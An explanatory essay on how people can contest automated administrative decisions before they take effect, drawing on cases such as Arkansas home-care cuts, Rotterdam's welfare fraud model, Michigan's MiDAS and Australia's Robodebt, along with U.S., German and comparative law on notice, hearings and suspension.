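# Contesting automated decisions before they take effect: explanation, suspension and outside review

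## From a score to its effect on a person

An automated decision is a decision about a person that a computer program makes, or shapes so heavily that the official who signs it adds little. Welfare agencies use such programs to set benefits and choose whom to investigate for fraud, banks to approve loans, and employers to screen job applications. Lawyers call a decision solely automated when no human has a meaningful part in the outcome. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts solely automated decisions and gives people a right to contest some of those it permits.

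A right to contest a decision does not by itself stop the decision from taking effect. Someone with good grounds for a challenge may win only after months without the money or care in dispute. Alongside newer debates about how to explain algorithms, there is therefore an older procedural question of whether a decision with serious consequences should wait until the affected person or an outside auditor has had the chance to examine and challenge the reasons for it. A decision takes effect when it changes something for the person, such as when a payment stops. Suspension means keeping a decision from taking effect until someone has heard a challenge or the time for one has passed. The decision-maker is the agency or company that uses the system and answers for its decisions (called the "deployer" in the EU's AI Act).

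### One termination, step by step

Arkansas pays for home care for people with disabilities through a program called ARChoices. A woman named Elder had received attendant care and home-delivered meals through the program since 2015. *Lawsuit for in-home care in Arkansas including Yellville woman continues*, a report by the local station KHOZ, gives the dates in her case from court documents. On January 15, 2019, the state assessed her with a tool that runs answers to questions about a person's needs through an algorithm. On March 15, 59 days later, the Department of Human Services notified her that it would end her place on the program. It did so ten days after the notice, on March 25, the same day it received her letter of appeal.

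Three recipients sued over cuts of this kind. According to their lawyers, Legal Aid of Arkansas, the three went without in-home care for several months (*Arkansas DHS agrees to pay $460,000 to settle case*, 2023).

Elder could not see how the department got from her answers to its letter. Those steps are easier to see in Rotterdam, because the city gave its fraud model to the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, which analysed it. The city used the model on its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021. Software took the data the city held on each person, including caseworkers' comments on physical appearance, and turned it into 315 features, the separate items of information that a model takes as input. One feature was the number of days a person had lived at their address, so a wrong moving date in a register could produce a wrong number in the model, even though nobody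 had typed that number.

The model computed a score between 0 and 1 from the features. Officials then ranked every recipient by score and investigated about 1,000 people in an average year, all drawn from the top tenth of the list. Whether a given score led to an investigation therefore depended on how everyone else had scored.

At this stage, no one's payment had been stopped. Some investigations checked only bank statements and proof of address, while in others investigators visited the home and reportedly counted the toothbrushes. The decisions came afterwards, and some people had their benefits cut or stopped, or faced large repayment demands, because of small errors. The gap between score and decision matters legally. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) recounts a Dutch court's ruling on SyRI, a government system for finding welfare fraud. The court held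 that submitting a risk report on someone had a significant effect on that person but no legal effect. On this view, a person who has been reported and waits for the formal decision before objecting has already been significantly affected.

Next, somebody has to record the decision, and this step limits all the later ones. Brandes (2026), in *Record Sufficiency*, points out that nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that the decision-maker never wrote down. A good record doesn't create a right to contest, but it makes an existing right usable. The paper also includes a small check of 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content. In 18 of them, no free text explained why the item fell under the platform's rule. A language model did the coding and Brandes checked it, so the count is rough, and content moderation is very different from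 home care.

The last steps are the notice and the stop, which may follow on a set date. The Otago Daily Times, in *Pensioner left distressed after double MSD botch-up*, reported the case of Tom Evison, an 84-year-old New Zealander. A letter dated July 21 reached him on July 25, warning that two of his payments would stop because he had not confirmed his circumstances by July 28. He had handed in the papers on July 21. On July 28 the ministry stopped his Disability Allowance anyway, because its staff had a backlog and had not processed his papers. It also stopped his Winter Energy Payment, because the law did not exempt that payment from the yearly confirmation, although it should have.

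### Written rules and learned ones

The New Zealand stoppages came from a rule-based program, which follows instructions people wrote. It suspended a payment if the person had not confirmed their circumstances by the due date. From 2016, Arkansas used a more elaborate rule-based program to allot hours of home care, a job nurses had done before. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' guide *ARChoices*, the method, known as RUGs, sorted each person into one of 23 groups, each with a fixed number of hours. Anyone with the rulebook, the person's answers and enough time could redo the sorting by hand.

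A rule-based decision can be traceable even if the rule is a bad one. The Arkansas department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data it used to set the hours, so it could show which group a person fell into but could no longer show why that group got those hours. People also don't always act on a mistake they can see. In New Zealand, the drafters of the law had forgotten to exempt pensioners' winter energy payments. The Otago Daily Times article *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reported that a staff member raised the problem on April 30 and senior leaders heard of it on August 13. In between, managers assured staff and clients that the system was working as the legislation intended, which the ministry's own review acknowledged was "technically correct".

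In a learned model, a program derives the scoring rules from data instead of a person writing them. Rotterdam's developers assembled records of people the city had already investigated, each labelled "fraud" or "no fraud" (honest mistakes counted as fraud too), and had a program search for patterns that separated the two groups. The program produced 500 decision trees, building each new one to correct the errors of those before it. Each tree is a branching series of up to nine questions about a person's features, and each path through it ends in a number. The numbers from all the trees were added up and scaled to give the person's score.

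The city owned all of this and could have printed it out, but the printout would have run to as many as 4,500 questions, none of which decides the outcome alone. The effect of each answer depends on the other answers in the same tree, and since each tree corrects errors left by the earlier ones, reading one alone is not much use. A model can therefore be opaque even to an owner who can inspect every step, because nobody can state the reason for a particular score in a sentence that a person could dispute.

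Lighthouse Reports had to run an experiment to learn how gender affected the scores. The reporters made two copies of the training data, set everyone in one copy to male and everyone in the other to female, ran both through the model and compared the scores person by person. (A counterfactual explanation states which changes to the inputs would have led to a different decision.) Comparing scores this way shows how much a feature changed a score, but not why the model gives that feature the weight it does.

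Some of the opacity was avoidable, though. Rotterdam's code contained a script for checking whether groups such as women or young people were over-represented among the high scores, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script. In a separate investigation, Lighthouse Reports found that Amsterdam later chose a type of learned model that its designers intended to be readable, with 15 features compared with Rotterdam's 315.

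### Where a challenge can enter

People can first challenge an automated decision system before anyone runs it on a real person. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) divides the life of such a system into commissioning, model building, decision-making and investigation. It argues for including commissioning because officials make consequential choices at that stage, when they define the problem and buy the tool. A challenge at this point can cover everyone the system would later affect, but the people with the most reason to bring one don't yet know that they will be affected.

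People have a second chance to intervene while the decision-maker is processing their data. Sarra (2020) notes in *Put Dialectics into the Machine* that under the GDPR they can already ask at this stage to see their data, have errors corrected or have the processing restricted, whereas the right to contest becomes available essentially at the end. A wrong moving date is easiest to fix at this stage, but people must know that the processing is happening. In Rotterdam, external auditors found that citizens had no way to tell whether the algorithm had flagged them, according to a report carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund.

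A decision can be suspended only between the time it is made and the time it takes effect. Elder had ten days, and Evison had three, counting from when his letter arrived. The length of this period isn't all that matters. Evison replied in time, but nobody read his reply before the deadline passed. A deadline protects a person only if someone reads the reply in time, or if the program delays acting until the reply has been read.

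A challenge made after a decision takes effect can only repair the harm. Evison was about $200 short that fortnight, an amount he described as a week's groceries, and the ministry paid him back the following week. The review counted more than 30,000 wrongly suspended payments. The ministry repaid those too, but offered no compensation because the law does not authorize any.

### Three purposes of an explanation

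*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes three things people may want when they demand an explanation of an automated decision.

Justification concerns whether the system as a whole is reliable, fair and legitimate enough to use on this population. The developers and the decision-maker bear the burden of proof, and experts have to produce the evidence by testing and auditing. Rotterdam's internal evaluation is evidence of this kind. It found the model only 50 percent more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection, which is a poor case for using it. Someone on the list also cannot learn from the evaluation whether she was put there by mistake.

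Recourse is advice on what a person could change to get a better decision next time. For example, a rejected job applicant learns that one more internship would have got her an interview, so she finds one. The exchange is cooperative and assumes that the rejection was sound. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) also identifies this assumption as what separates recourse from contestation. Recourse is close to absurd for someone in Elder's position, because the care depends on need and the change most likely to restore it is becoming more disabled.

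In contestation, the affected person claims that a decision already made was wrong and wants it reviewed, corrected or revoked. The two sides have opposed interests here, because a decision-maker that helps people find its errors may invite lawsuits. The person with the least information therefore has to find the error. Huang and Grote deliberately exclude from their account decisions in which a human official weighs the model's output, where a challenger would also need to know what the official did with it. This leaves out much real administration, including Rotterdam's.

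They distinguish two standards for the evidence needed to contest a decision. Evidence meets the triggering standard if it shows a serious enough possibility of error that someone should look again, and the overturn standard if it is enough to reverse the decision. In their example, a bank's automated system refuses Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. Suppose, with numbers invented here, that the bank's limit is 40 percent and its record has her at 46 percent. If Aisha can show that the record is out of date, she has met the triggering standard, and the bank should correct the figure and run the application again. A corrected figure of 35 percent would overturn the refusal, but at 42 percent the refusal would stand, even though she had shown that the bank's record was wrong.

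The example also separates two questions that people often confuse, whether an explanation accurately describes what the program did and whether the decision was right. "We refused you because your ratio was 46 and our limit is 40" is accurate both in the version where the refusal was right and in the version where it was wrong. An accurate explanation therefore doesn't settle whether the decision should stand, though it may show the person where to look for errors. A decision can even be overturned for lack of an adequate explanation. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported in *Attorney fees awarded in Medicaid-hours suit* that a hearing officer who overturned one man's cut in care hours had found the department's written explanation inadequate.

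A suspension rule has to set the standard a person must meet to have a decision put on hold. If the rule uses the overturn standard, she has to prove her whole case just to have the decision suspended while it is reviewed. The triggering standard is lower, and some rules require even less. Legal Aid of Arkansas reads the US Constitution as allowing a person facing a benefit cut to keep the benefit simply by appealing. This position has roots in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the 1970 case in which the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state ends welfare payments.

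### Stopping one decision or stopping the system

An Arkansas court first protected only the people who sued, then banned the algorithm for everyone. Seven people had challenged the way the state adopted the RUGs method. On February 7, 2017, a judge temporarily barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from reassessing the plaintiffs and reducing their hours under RUGs, according to the department's *Court Ordered Information*. The department could still cut everyone else's hours, and its own review in May 2016 had found that 47 percent of the program's beneficiaries had suffered a cut. In May 2018, the same court banned the algorithm until the department properly announced rules for it, the Associated Press (2018) reported. The formula had set hours for about 8,000 people.

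The second order rested on the department's failure to give the public adequate notice before it adopted the method. The judge did not need to find that any particular person had too few hours, and a person who did have too few could have challenged that without showing anything about rulemaking. The evidence that stops a system can be entirely different from the evidence that overturns a decision. Rotterdam paused its whole model in 2021 because, the city said, it had found bias that it could not remove. The pause spared future recipients from being ranked but did not, by itself, help people whose benefits the city had already cut.

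The EU's AI Act contains a duty to suspend use of an entire system. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, a deployer must suspend use of a high-risk system and inform the authorities if it has reason to think the system may present a risk, even when used according to its instructions. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, this duty applies only from December 2, 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* page.

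The Act gives individuals a right to explanation. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person whom a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain from the deployer a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of "the decision taken". The article does not require the deployer to delay putting the decision into effect while the person waits for the explanation, reads it or responds to it. Its wording would not prohibit a deployer from stopping a payment and sending a full and truthful explanation weeks later. Any right to keep the payment in the meantime has to come from another law.

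## Legal rules that hold a decision back until it is challenged

The right to keep receiving American welfare payments while disputing their termination goes back to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). When the plaintiffs first sued, New York City could stop a person's welfare without any prior notice or hearing. Juan DeJesus, one of the 20 named plaintiffs, lost his payments because he refused counseling and rehabilitation for drug addiction, though he maintained that he did not use drugs. The city restored his payments the day after he filed his complaint, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had determined whether he used drugs.

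The city then introduced a procedure that required a caseworker who doubted a recipient's eligibility to discuss it with the recipient and then persuade a supervisor. If the supervisor agreed, the recipient got a letter allowing seven days to request a review by a higher official. The recipient could send that official a written statement but could not meet him or question anyone whose statements the city relied on. If the official agreed with the supervisor, payment stopped at once. The recipient could get a full hearing only afterwards, and anyone who won got the withheld money back. State rules required the hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but officials did not meet these limits.

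The Court held that, for welfare, the later hearing was not enough. A person who wrongly loses welfare loses "the very means by which to live while he waits", and the search for food and rent takes up the attention he would need to fight the decision. The Court gave this more weight than the state's interest in saving money and staff time. It accepted that earlier hearings would cost more, and that the state would probably never recover what it paid in the meantime to people who turned out not to qualify, since they would have no assets to seize.

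The hearing the Court required is fairly modest. The agency must give timely notice with detailed reasons. The recipient may speak in person, question adverse witnesses and bring a lawyer, though the state need not supply one. The official who decides must not have taken part in the decision under review, must rely only on the law and the evidence presented at the hearing, and must state the reasons and evidence for the result. The Court insisted that recipients be allowed to speak because many could not write well enough to argue on paper, and because it did not trust the caseworker who had gathered the facts against someone to present that person's side. The Court was not considering risk scores in 1970, but an official who must decide on evidence the recipient can answer would have trouble justifying a decision by a score that nobody at the hearing can explain.

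In *Goldberg*, the Court did not find seven days' notice too short in itself, but said some cases might need longer. *Legal Basis*, a page of the Missouri Department of Social Services' staff manual, attributes to *Goldberg* a right to written notice at least 10 days ahead, but that figure comes from federal regulations and does not appear in the opinion.

The Court did not require a prior hearing for every decision. Officials may seize spoiled food or bar a contractor from government business before hearing objections, because the public may be at risk and the loss is less likely to leave someone destitute. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Court declined to require a hearing before disability benefits are terminated.

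### Keeping a benefit during an appeal

A footnote in *Goldberg* allowed a simpler arrangement, in which a state skips the preliminary hearing and keeps paying until the full one. Two large programs, SNAP (the federal food-stamp program) and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), work this way. Medicaid also pays for home care like Elder's.

A state agency must normally mail a household a notice at least 10 days before cutting or ending its SNAP benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notice of adverse action*, the agency must explain the proposed action and the reason for it in easily understandable language, give a phone number, and tell the household that it can have a hearing and keep its benefits until then. The agency must also warn the household that it will owe money if it keeps the benefits and loses the hearing, and mention free legal help if any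 is available.

To keep its benefits, the household must ask for a hearing, orally if it wishes, before the notice period ends. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2025), the agency then continues paying at the old level unless the household specifically waives continued benefits. If the household leaves the waiver part of the form blank, the agency must assume that it wants the payments to continue. The state has 60 days from the request to hold the hearing and announce a decision, or longer if the household asks for a postponement.

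The household has 90 days to ask for a hearing. If it asks on day 30, it will get one but will go without the disputed benefits until the decision, unless it had a good reason for being late. The ten-day period therefore matters more than the 90-day one to anyone with no savings. It runs from the day the agency mails the letter. Evison's letter in New Zealand arrived four days after its date, and the same delay in a SNAP case could leave a household six days to understand the notice and respond. States can be more generous. A 2015 revision of the Texas Health and Human Services' *Continued Benefits* gives 13 days and counts a request by its postmark.

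If the household loses, the agency must claim back everything it overpaid. For example, a household that kept a benefit of $300 a month for two months while awaiting the decision would owe $600 if it lost. If the household is still in the program, the agency can deduct the debt from later SNAP benefits, a means of collection that the *Goldberg* Court did not count on.

Continued benefits are therefore like a loan that the household must repay only if it loses. It has a few days to decide whether to take that risk, often with no information beyond the notice. The choice is easy if the notice gives an income figure the household knows is wrong. But if the notice reports only that a computer has assigned a different level of need, a cautious person may give up benefits she was entitled to because she is afraid of the debt.

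She can ask for more information before choosing. The agency must give her, free of charge, the materials she needs to decide whether to request a hearing. Records she has had no chance to contest may not affect the official's decision at the hearing. Read literally, this rule would exclude a secret risk score. But an agency could still use the score to choose whom to investigate, as Rotterdam did, and then present ordinary evidence such as bank statements.

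Medicaid's rules are similar, but the differences can harm recipients. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Content of notice* requires the notice to state what the agency intends to do and why. Its *Advance notice* (2013) requires the agency to send the notice at least 10 days before the "date of action", which the Code (2019) defines as the date on which the cut is meant to become effective. The Code lets an agency shorten the notice to five days if it has facts that indicate probable fraud. People whom a fraud-detection system flags could therefore get half the usual time to answer, although it is doubtful that a score alone amounts to "facts".

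If the person asks for a hearing before the date of action, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Maintaining services* forbids the Medicaid agency to end or reduce her services until it has a decision, unless the only issue turns out to be one of law or policy. If the state wins, it may recover the cost of services it provided solely because of the appeal, according to the National Health Law Program's *Recoupment Following an Adverse Medicaid Appeal*. Recovery is optional for the state, whereas a SNAP agency must seek repayment. This discretion matters because months of home care can cost far more than months of groceries.

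The word "before" in the federal wording may have mattered to Elder. The Arkansas department received her letter on March 25, the date of action, so she was a day late by that wording alone if the date of receipt counts. Massachusetts has a more lenient rule for food stamps. According to Mass Legal Services' *How much time do I have to ask for a fair hearing*, a request is in time if it arrives before the effective date or within 10 days of mailing, whichever is later. Elder's letter would have met that test if the department mailed its notice on the day it was dated. Federal Medicaid rules also let a state reinstate services after a slightly late request, so the deadline did not require the department to leave her without care.

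### When the rule changes for everyone

These protections are designed for decisions an agency makes about one household. In 1981 Congress changed the benefit calculation for every SNAP household with earnings, lowering the share of earned income that the program ignored from 20 percent to 18 percent. For a household earning $1,000 a month, the income that counted would rise from $800 to $820.

Massachusetts mailed a notice to more than 16,000 benefit recipients. A court blocked it because it gave no clear date from which to count the time for an appeal, so the state sent another. The second notice told people that their benefits would go down or stop, without saying which or by how much. Recipients argued that they could not spot a mistake in a calculation the state had not shown them, and two lower courts agreed that the notice violated the Constitution.

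The U.S. Supreme Court reversed those rulings in *Atkins v. Parker* (1985). It reasoned that Congress may lower a benefit for everyone without hearing each recipient, because the political process protects people affected by a general law. Mistakes in individual cases were a separate problem, which the notice addressed by offering a hearing and the old benefit until it was held. According to the evidence, every member of the group who had contacted the department had kept the old benefit until the hearing.

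The recipients pointed out that the state's computers already held the data needed to include a separate calculation in each letter. The Court accepted that this might well be true and that such letters might have helped prevent errors, but held that the regulations did not require them. This may be right as a reading of the law, but the policy is harder to defend now, because a program that computes each household's new benefit can print the figures at almost no cost. The current SNAP rule still exempts many mass changes from individual notice, but not those based on computer matches, in which a state compares its records with another database.

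During a mass change, a household can keep its old SNAP benefit only if it claims that the agency miscalculated, or misread or misapplied federal law. A household that only thinks the new rule is unjust receives the lower amount while it contests the change.

The *Atkins* Court added that the case would have been different if the cuts had rested on facts about individuals and the state had denied them notice and a chance to be heard. A new algorithm is hard to classify this way because it can combine a general rule with findings about individuals. When Arkansas adopted RUGs, the number of hours attached to each of the 23 groups was a general rule, but placing Elder or anyone else in a group was a finding about that person. Under the Court's reasoning, a person could demand to be heard on her placement. She would have had no such claim about the hours if a legislature had set them, but a department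 set them without properly telling the public. The rule and the findings are even harder to separate in a learned model, because retraining changes the rule and many individual scores together. No legislature votes on those changes.

### Shorter pauses in hiring and health care

The constitutional right in *Goldberg* binds governments but not private employers. In American hiring, the nearest equivalent is the pre-adverse-action notice required by the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Before an employer rejects an applicant wholly or partly because of a background-check company's report, it must give her, without being asked, a copy of the report and a written summary of her rights. If the report wrongly lists another person's conviction under her name, she can tell the employer and dispute the entry with the background-check company.

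The Act doesn't specify how many days must pass between this notice and the rejection, or require the employer to keep the job open while the company investigates, which can take weeks. An applicant who fails to change the employer's mind owes no money, but she loses the job and receives a second notice after the rejection. The report contains the data that the employer bought, but doesn't explain how the employer or its software weighed it. An employer that rejects people based on their own application forms has no report to send. Whether a score from an outside vendor counts as a report under the Act is disputed.

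Medicare, the federal health insurance mainly for people aged 65 and over, lets patients ask for an independent review when a hospital, nursing home or home-care agency decides that their covered care should end. The provider must give the patient written notice of the decision. She must request the review almost immediately, by the day of discharge if she is in a hospital, and the reviewer rules within days.

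A patient's protection during the review depends on where she is being treated. A hospital patient who asks for a review in time can stay until shortly after the ruling without paying for the extra days, apart from her usual share of the costs. A nursing home may not bill a patient for the disputed care during the review, but if she loses, she owes for the care she received after the date in the notice. Because the nursing home rule only delays the bill, a quick ruling protects her more than the delay does. But a quick review also makes it harder for her to gather evidence, particularly if the decision rests on a prediction about her recovery that she has not seen.

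### Suspension as the default, and eleven legal systems compared

Under section 80 of Germany's Code of Administrative Court Procedure (VwGO), a formal objection or a lawsuit against an order has "suspensive effect" by default, so the authority may not enforce the order while the challenge is pending. The person affected normally has a month from notification to object. She does not have to request a suspension separately, show hardship or persuade anyone that she is likely to win. If she loses, the authority can enforce the order.

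The exceptions are wide and include demands for taxes and other public charges, urgent police measures, and any further cases that a statute exempts. An authority can also order immediate enforcement if the public interest or another party's overriding interest calls for it, but must generally justify this in writing. The affected person then has to go to court to have the suspension restored. For taxes and charges, the authority should suspend collection if there are serious doubts about whether the demand is lawful. That test is close to Huang and Grote's triggering standard.

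Suspension is one of several protections against a mistaken order, and countries combine these protections differently. *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions* (De Bellis, 2026) compares how eleven legal systems would treat three invented cases. The systems are those of seven EU countries, the EU itself, the United Kingdom, the United States and China. National experts supplied the answers, which are informed predictions about courts rather than records of real cases.

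In the first case, a data-mining program sends a taxpayer a demand for more tax and a penalty for fraud. The authority gives no reason beyond the program's result, although the taxpayer's income was the same as the year before. Courts in all the legal systems could annul the penalty. The main ground would be the lack of reasons in Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and the UK, and the lack of proof in Germany and Estonia.

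The systems differ more over what taxpayers must do before going to court. France, Germany and the Netherlands require them to go back to the tax authority first. In the UK, they must follow a procedure that gives the authority a chance to reconsider. In China, they may choose between internal review and a lawsuit, while in Austria the authority has no power to review the decision. De Bellis values these internal reviews because they let a human official explain or correct what the program produced.

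Her comparison leaves aside whether the taxpayer has to pay while he waits for an internal review. If payment can wait, a compulsory review may save him the cost of a lawsuit, but otherwise he has to go through another stage without the money. A German taxpayer generally has to pay, since his objection does not by itself stop collection. Going to court may not end the wait either, because Dutch and British courts would send the matter back to the authority for a new decision, whereas German, French and Austrian tax courts can settle the correct amount themselves.

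In the second case, which is hypothetical, a program flags an unemployed man as a possible fraudster, and the notice asks him to prove that he is out of work. He has to repay his benefit and pay a penalty only if he fails to do so. De Bellis reports that an American court would be less likely to find a constitutional violation here than in real cases where automated systems demanded payment immediately. Asking for proof before demanding payment takes little effort and can catch some errors without a hearing, but the flagged person still has to prove his innocence. Most of the people flagged in this case are non-citizens, and in some countries a court would dismiss the claim for lack of proof of unemployment without examining whether the program discriminates.

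In the third case, police software identifies a heavily tattooed man as a potential hooligan. He first gets a warning and later, after someone accuses him of assault, an immediate ban from sports events. He could challenge the warning by itself in Germany and the Netherlands, but not in the EU's own courts or in China. In Austria, it would depend on whether the police had issued the warning as a formal decision. Where he could not challenge the warning, a rule that suspends an order when someone challenges it would not apply, and he would have to wait for the ban to bring a challenge.

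### Taking away and refusing

Suspending a decision keeps the person's existing situation in place. Elder would have kept meals and an attendant. A woman with the same disability whose first application failed on the same assessment would have had no care whether or not the refusal was suspended.

American benefit rules closely follow this distinction. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Fair Hearings for Applicants and Beneficiaries* (1979) gives a Medicaid hearing to anyone whose claim the state denies or fails to act on promptly, but the rule on maintaining services covers only services a person already receives. The Texas manual reserves continued benefits for households "previously certified". An archived Arizona Department of Economic Security page, *Continuing Benefits*, tells staff not to continue benefits when the appeal concerns a denial.

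The reasoning in *Goldberg* does not fully support treating recipients and applicants differently. The Court was concerned about people who had nothing to live on during the dispute, and a first-time applicant may be just as poor as someone whose payments have stopped. One possible defense of the distinction is that an agency has already found the recipient eligible, which is some evidence in her favor. People also make plans around money they already receive. Neither reason makes a program's wrongful rejection much less harmful to an applicant who has no food.

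Protecting recipients may even hurt applicants. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *Goldberg*, argued that a government that could not easily stop paying would investigate more thoroughly before it started. He predicted that many people would "never get on the rolls" or would remain destitute during the investigation. He gave no evidence for this, and he assumed that later courts would extend the protection to cover years of litigation. Still, the incentive he described is real enough. An agency with an automated screening system could respond by raising the threshold for new applicants, who have no benefit to keep while they appeal.

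Whether a household is losing a benefit or being refused one also depends on when its approval period ends. SNAP approves households for a set period, and benefits continued during an appeal stop when that period ends, even if the hearing has not taken place. The household must then apply again and, for the purposes of suspension, is much like any other applicant. Shorter approval periods therefore weaken the protection without any change to the rules on appeals. Households have a partial safeguard against delays caused by the state. If an eligible household applies in time but the agency fails to finish the renewal, the agency must keep processing the case and provide a full month's benefits for the first month of the new period.

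An applicant would need the decision-maker to give her something provisionally. An agency could do this for a public benefit by paying from the date of the appeal and claiming the money back if she loses, as SNAP already does with recipients. Black's objection would then apply more strongly, because the agency would pay more people who turn out not to qualify and would often find it hard to recover the money.

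Private decisions are harder to suspend. A bank that provisionally grants a mortgage has already lent the price of a house, and reversing the loan could mean forcing a sale. Holding a job open delays the employer and can hurt the next candidate, who may need the work just as badly. A pause of a few days before the employer makes a final choice is easier to justify, and the Fair Credit Reporting Act provides roughly that. The pause helps most when the background check comes last and the employer already wants to hire the person. When a program rejects an applicant at the first screening, there is no particular vacancy that the employer could hold for her.

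German law deals with refusals under section 123 of the same code. A court can provisionally grant what an applicant was refused, but she must show that she probably has a right to it and that the matter is urgent, and courts are reluctant to give her in advance what she is suing for. Under section 80, filing an objection to an order is usually enough to suspend it, whereas an applicant who was refused must first convince a judge and so needs evidence about the refusal much earlier.

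## Automated decisions that took effect before people could answer them

Michigan gave people 30 days to protest a finding of unemployment fraud before it collected any money from them. Between October 2013 and August 2015, many people missed the deadline because they did not know the state had accused them. The Unemployment Insurance Agency was using a program called MiDAS to investigate fraud, and the program sent the first letter, processed the reply and issued the finding without any employee involved.

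### A finding of fraud by default

The fullest account of how this worked comes from the dissenting judge in FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*, the 2023 appeal ruling in a lawsuit over the program. At that stage of the case, judges had to read disputed facts in the plaintiffs' favor. An investigation usually began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's wages and benefits. To compare them, the program spread the person's income for a quarter evenly over the 13 weeks. In the judge's example, a woman draws benefits in January and earns $1,300 at a new job in March. MiDAS counts this as $100 a week from the start of January, so she appears to have been working while she claimed benefits.

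The program then sent her a questionnaire that did not contain the word "fraud". It asked whether she had intentionally given false information, and ignored the answer if it was no. It then asked why she believed she was entitled to benefits, and offered eight answers. If she chose "I needed the money", or said that someone else had filed or reported for her, MiDAS recorded fraud. If she chose one of four other answers, it decided that she had made a mistake and demanded repayment. Only "Other" took her case out of the automated process, and the program disregarded any explanation she wrote beside the other seven answers. An innocent person could easily think that "I needed the money" was a sensible reason for getting unemployment benefits.

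The agency had to receive the form within ten calendar days of the mailing date, so mailing time reduced the time people had to respond. Failing to respond also counted as fraud, and the U.S. Department of Labor found that most of the automatic fraud findings involved people who had not responded. MiDAS searched back six years, so it sent letters to people who had long since stopped claiming, at the addresses they had given when they claimed. According to the complaint summarized in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan), it also posted questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer used. Thousands of letters came back undelivered, and nobody followed them up.

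After making the finding, the agency sent three more letters in separate envelopes, with the finding, the disqualification and the bill. The bill included the benefits, a penalty of four times that amount and interest of 1 percent a month. For $400 in benefits paid four years earlier, the total would be $3,232. The letters gave a telephone number, but Michigan's Auditor General found that over 90 percent of calls to it went unanswered. People who appealed had not seen the agency's evidence before they arrived at the hearing.

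The agency took tax refunds and part of people's wages if they did not protest. Kristin Mendyk discovered her $32,758 debt three years later, when she applied for benefits again. By then the agency had already taken both from her. Patti Jo Cahoo found her $34,475 debt on her credit report while preparing to file for bankruptcy.

The agency's own review of MiDAS, finished in 2017, found that about 85 percent of the 40,195 fraud findings the system had made alone were wrong, as were about 44 percent of another 22,589 in which staff had played some part. Together that is roughly 44,000 false findings of fraud, though some of those people may still have received too much money through an honest mistake. This wider review is a better guide than the often repeated figure that 93 percent of 22,427 findings involved no fraud, which the dissenting judge noted had since come into question. The lower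 error rate in the second group doesn't prove that staff halved the errors, since the two groups of cases may have differed. Even that lower rate is far too high for an accusation that carries a fourfold penalty.

### Why the second Michigan ruling came out differently

Cahoo, Mendyk and others sued agency officials for damages. Qualified immunity protects such officials unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. In 2019 the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan, denied them immunity, according to Justia's summary of *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). The court had to assume that the allegations were true, and the plaintiffs alleged that MiDAS ended people's benefits and led to the seizure of their refunds without giving them a real chance to respond first. The right to a hearing before such a loss was well settled, and the court saw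 no reason to treat a termination differently because a computer had prompted it.

In 2023 the same court ruled for the officials without retracting anything it had said in 2019. By then only four individual claims remained, because the trial judge had refused to let the plaintiffs represent everyone else MiDAS had accused. The evidence showed that none of the four women had been receiving benefits when MiDAS flagged her, so the program had not cut off a current payment. The agency had sent each woman notices allowing 30 days to protest, and it took money or refused new benefits only months or years later. The majority held that no earlier case clearly established that this procedure was inadequate.

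The majority did not decide whether the questionnaire was constitutional. It also set aside the failure to deliver letters, because no evidence tied that failure to the two supervisors left in the case. It set aside the automatic findings too, because the trial judge had not held the supervisors responsible for them. The majority said it would have ruled the same way if staff had run the process by hand, though it agreed that MiDAS was "difficult to defend as a matter of policy".

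The dissenting judge thought the loss came with the finding, which disqualified a woman from benefits and put her in debt. On that view, the questionnaire was her only chance to answer before the loss. The majority's date better fits the ordinary meaning of when a decision takes effect, at least for the money, because nobody had yet taken any from a refund or a paycheck. But the majority credited the state with a delay that the women could not use, since a person whose letter went to an old address gains nothing from having 30 days, or three years, to answer it.

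In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, the agency argued that the people MiDAS had accused sued too late, because the time limit ran from the notices. The Michigan Supreme Court held in 2019 that it ran from the later date when the agency took their property. In 2022 the court allowed them to seek damages under the state constitution, and that October the state agreed to settle for $20 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, the state had agreed in an earlier federal case to suspend all collection under the automated system. New legislation also prohibited fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer.

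### The same arithmetic in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme made the same averaging mistake as MiDAS on a larger scale. From 2015 to 2019, the government compared people's welfare records with their annual income from the tax office and asked them to explain any mismatch. If someone did not reply or could not produce payslips, which might be years old, the program spread her annual income evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt from the result. A student who claimed benefits during term and worked full time over the summer would appear to have hidden income for months.

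The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion in this way from about 433,000 people. In 2019, it conceded in court that a debt based on averaging alone was unlawful, and the next year it announced refunds.

A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, reported on Robodebt in 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow this kind of averaging. The commission also found that people had won individual appeals against averaged debts, and that the department had neither challenged those decisions in court nor changed its method. The scheme therefore kept producing such debts even as appeals corrected some of them. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had no way of knowing that someone had already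 won an appeal.

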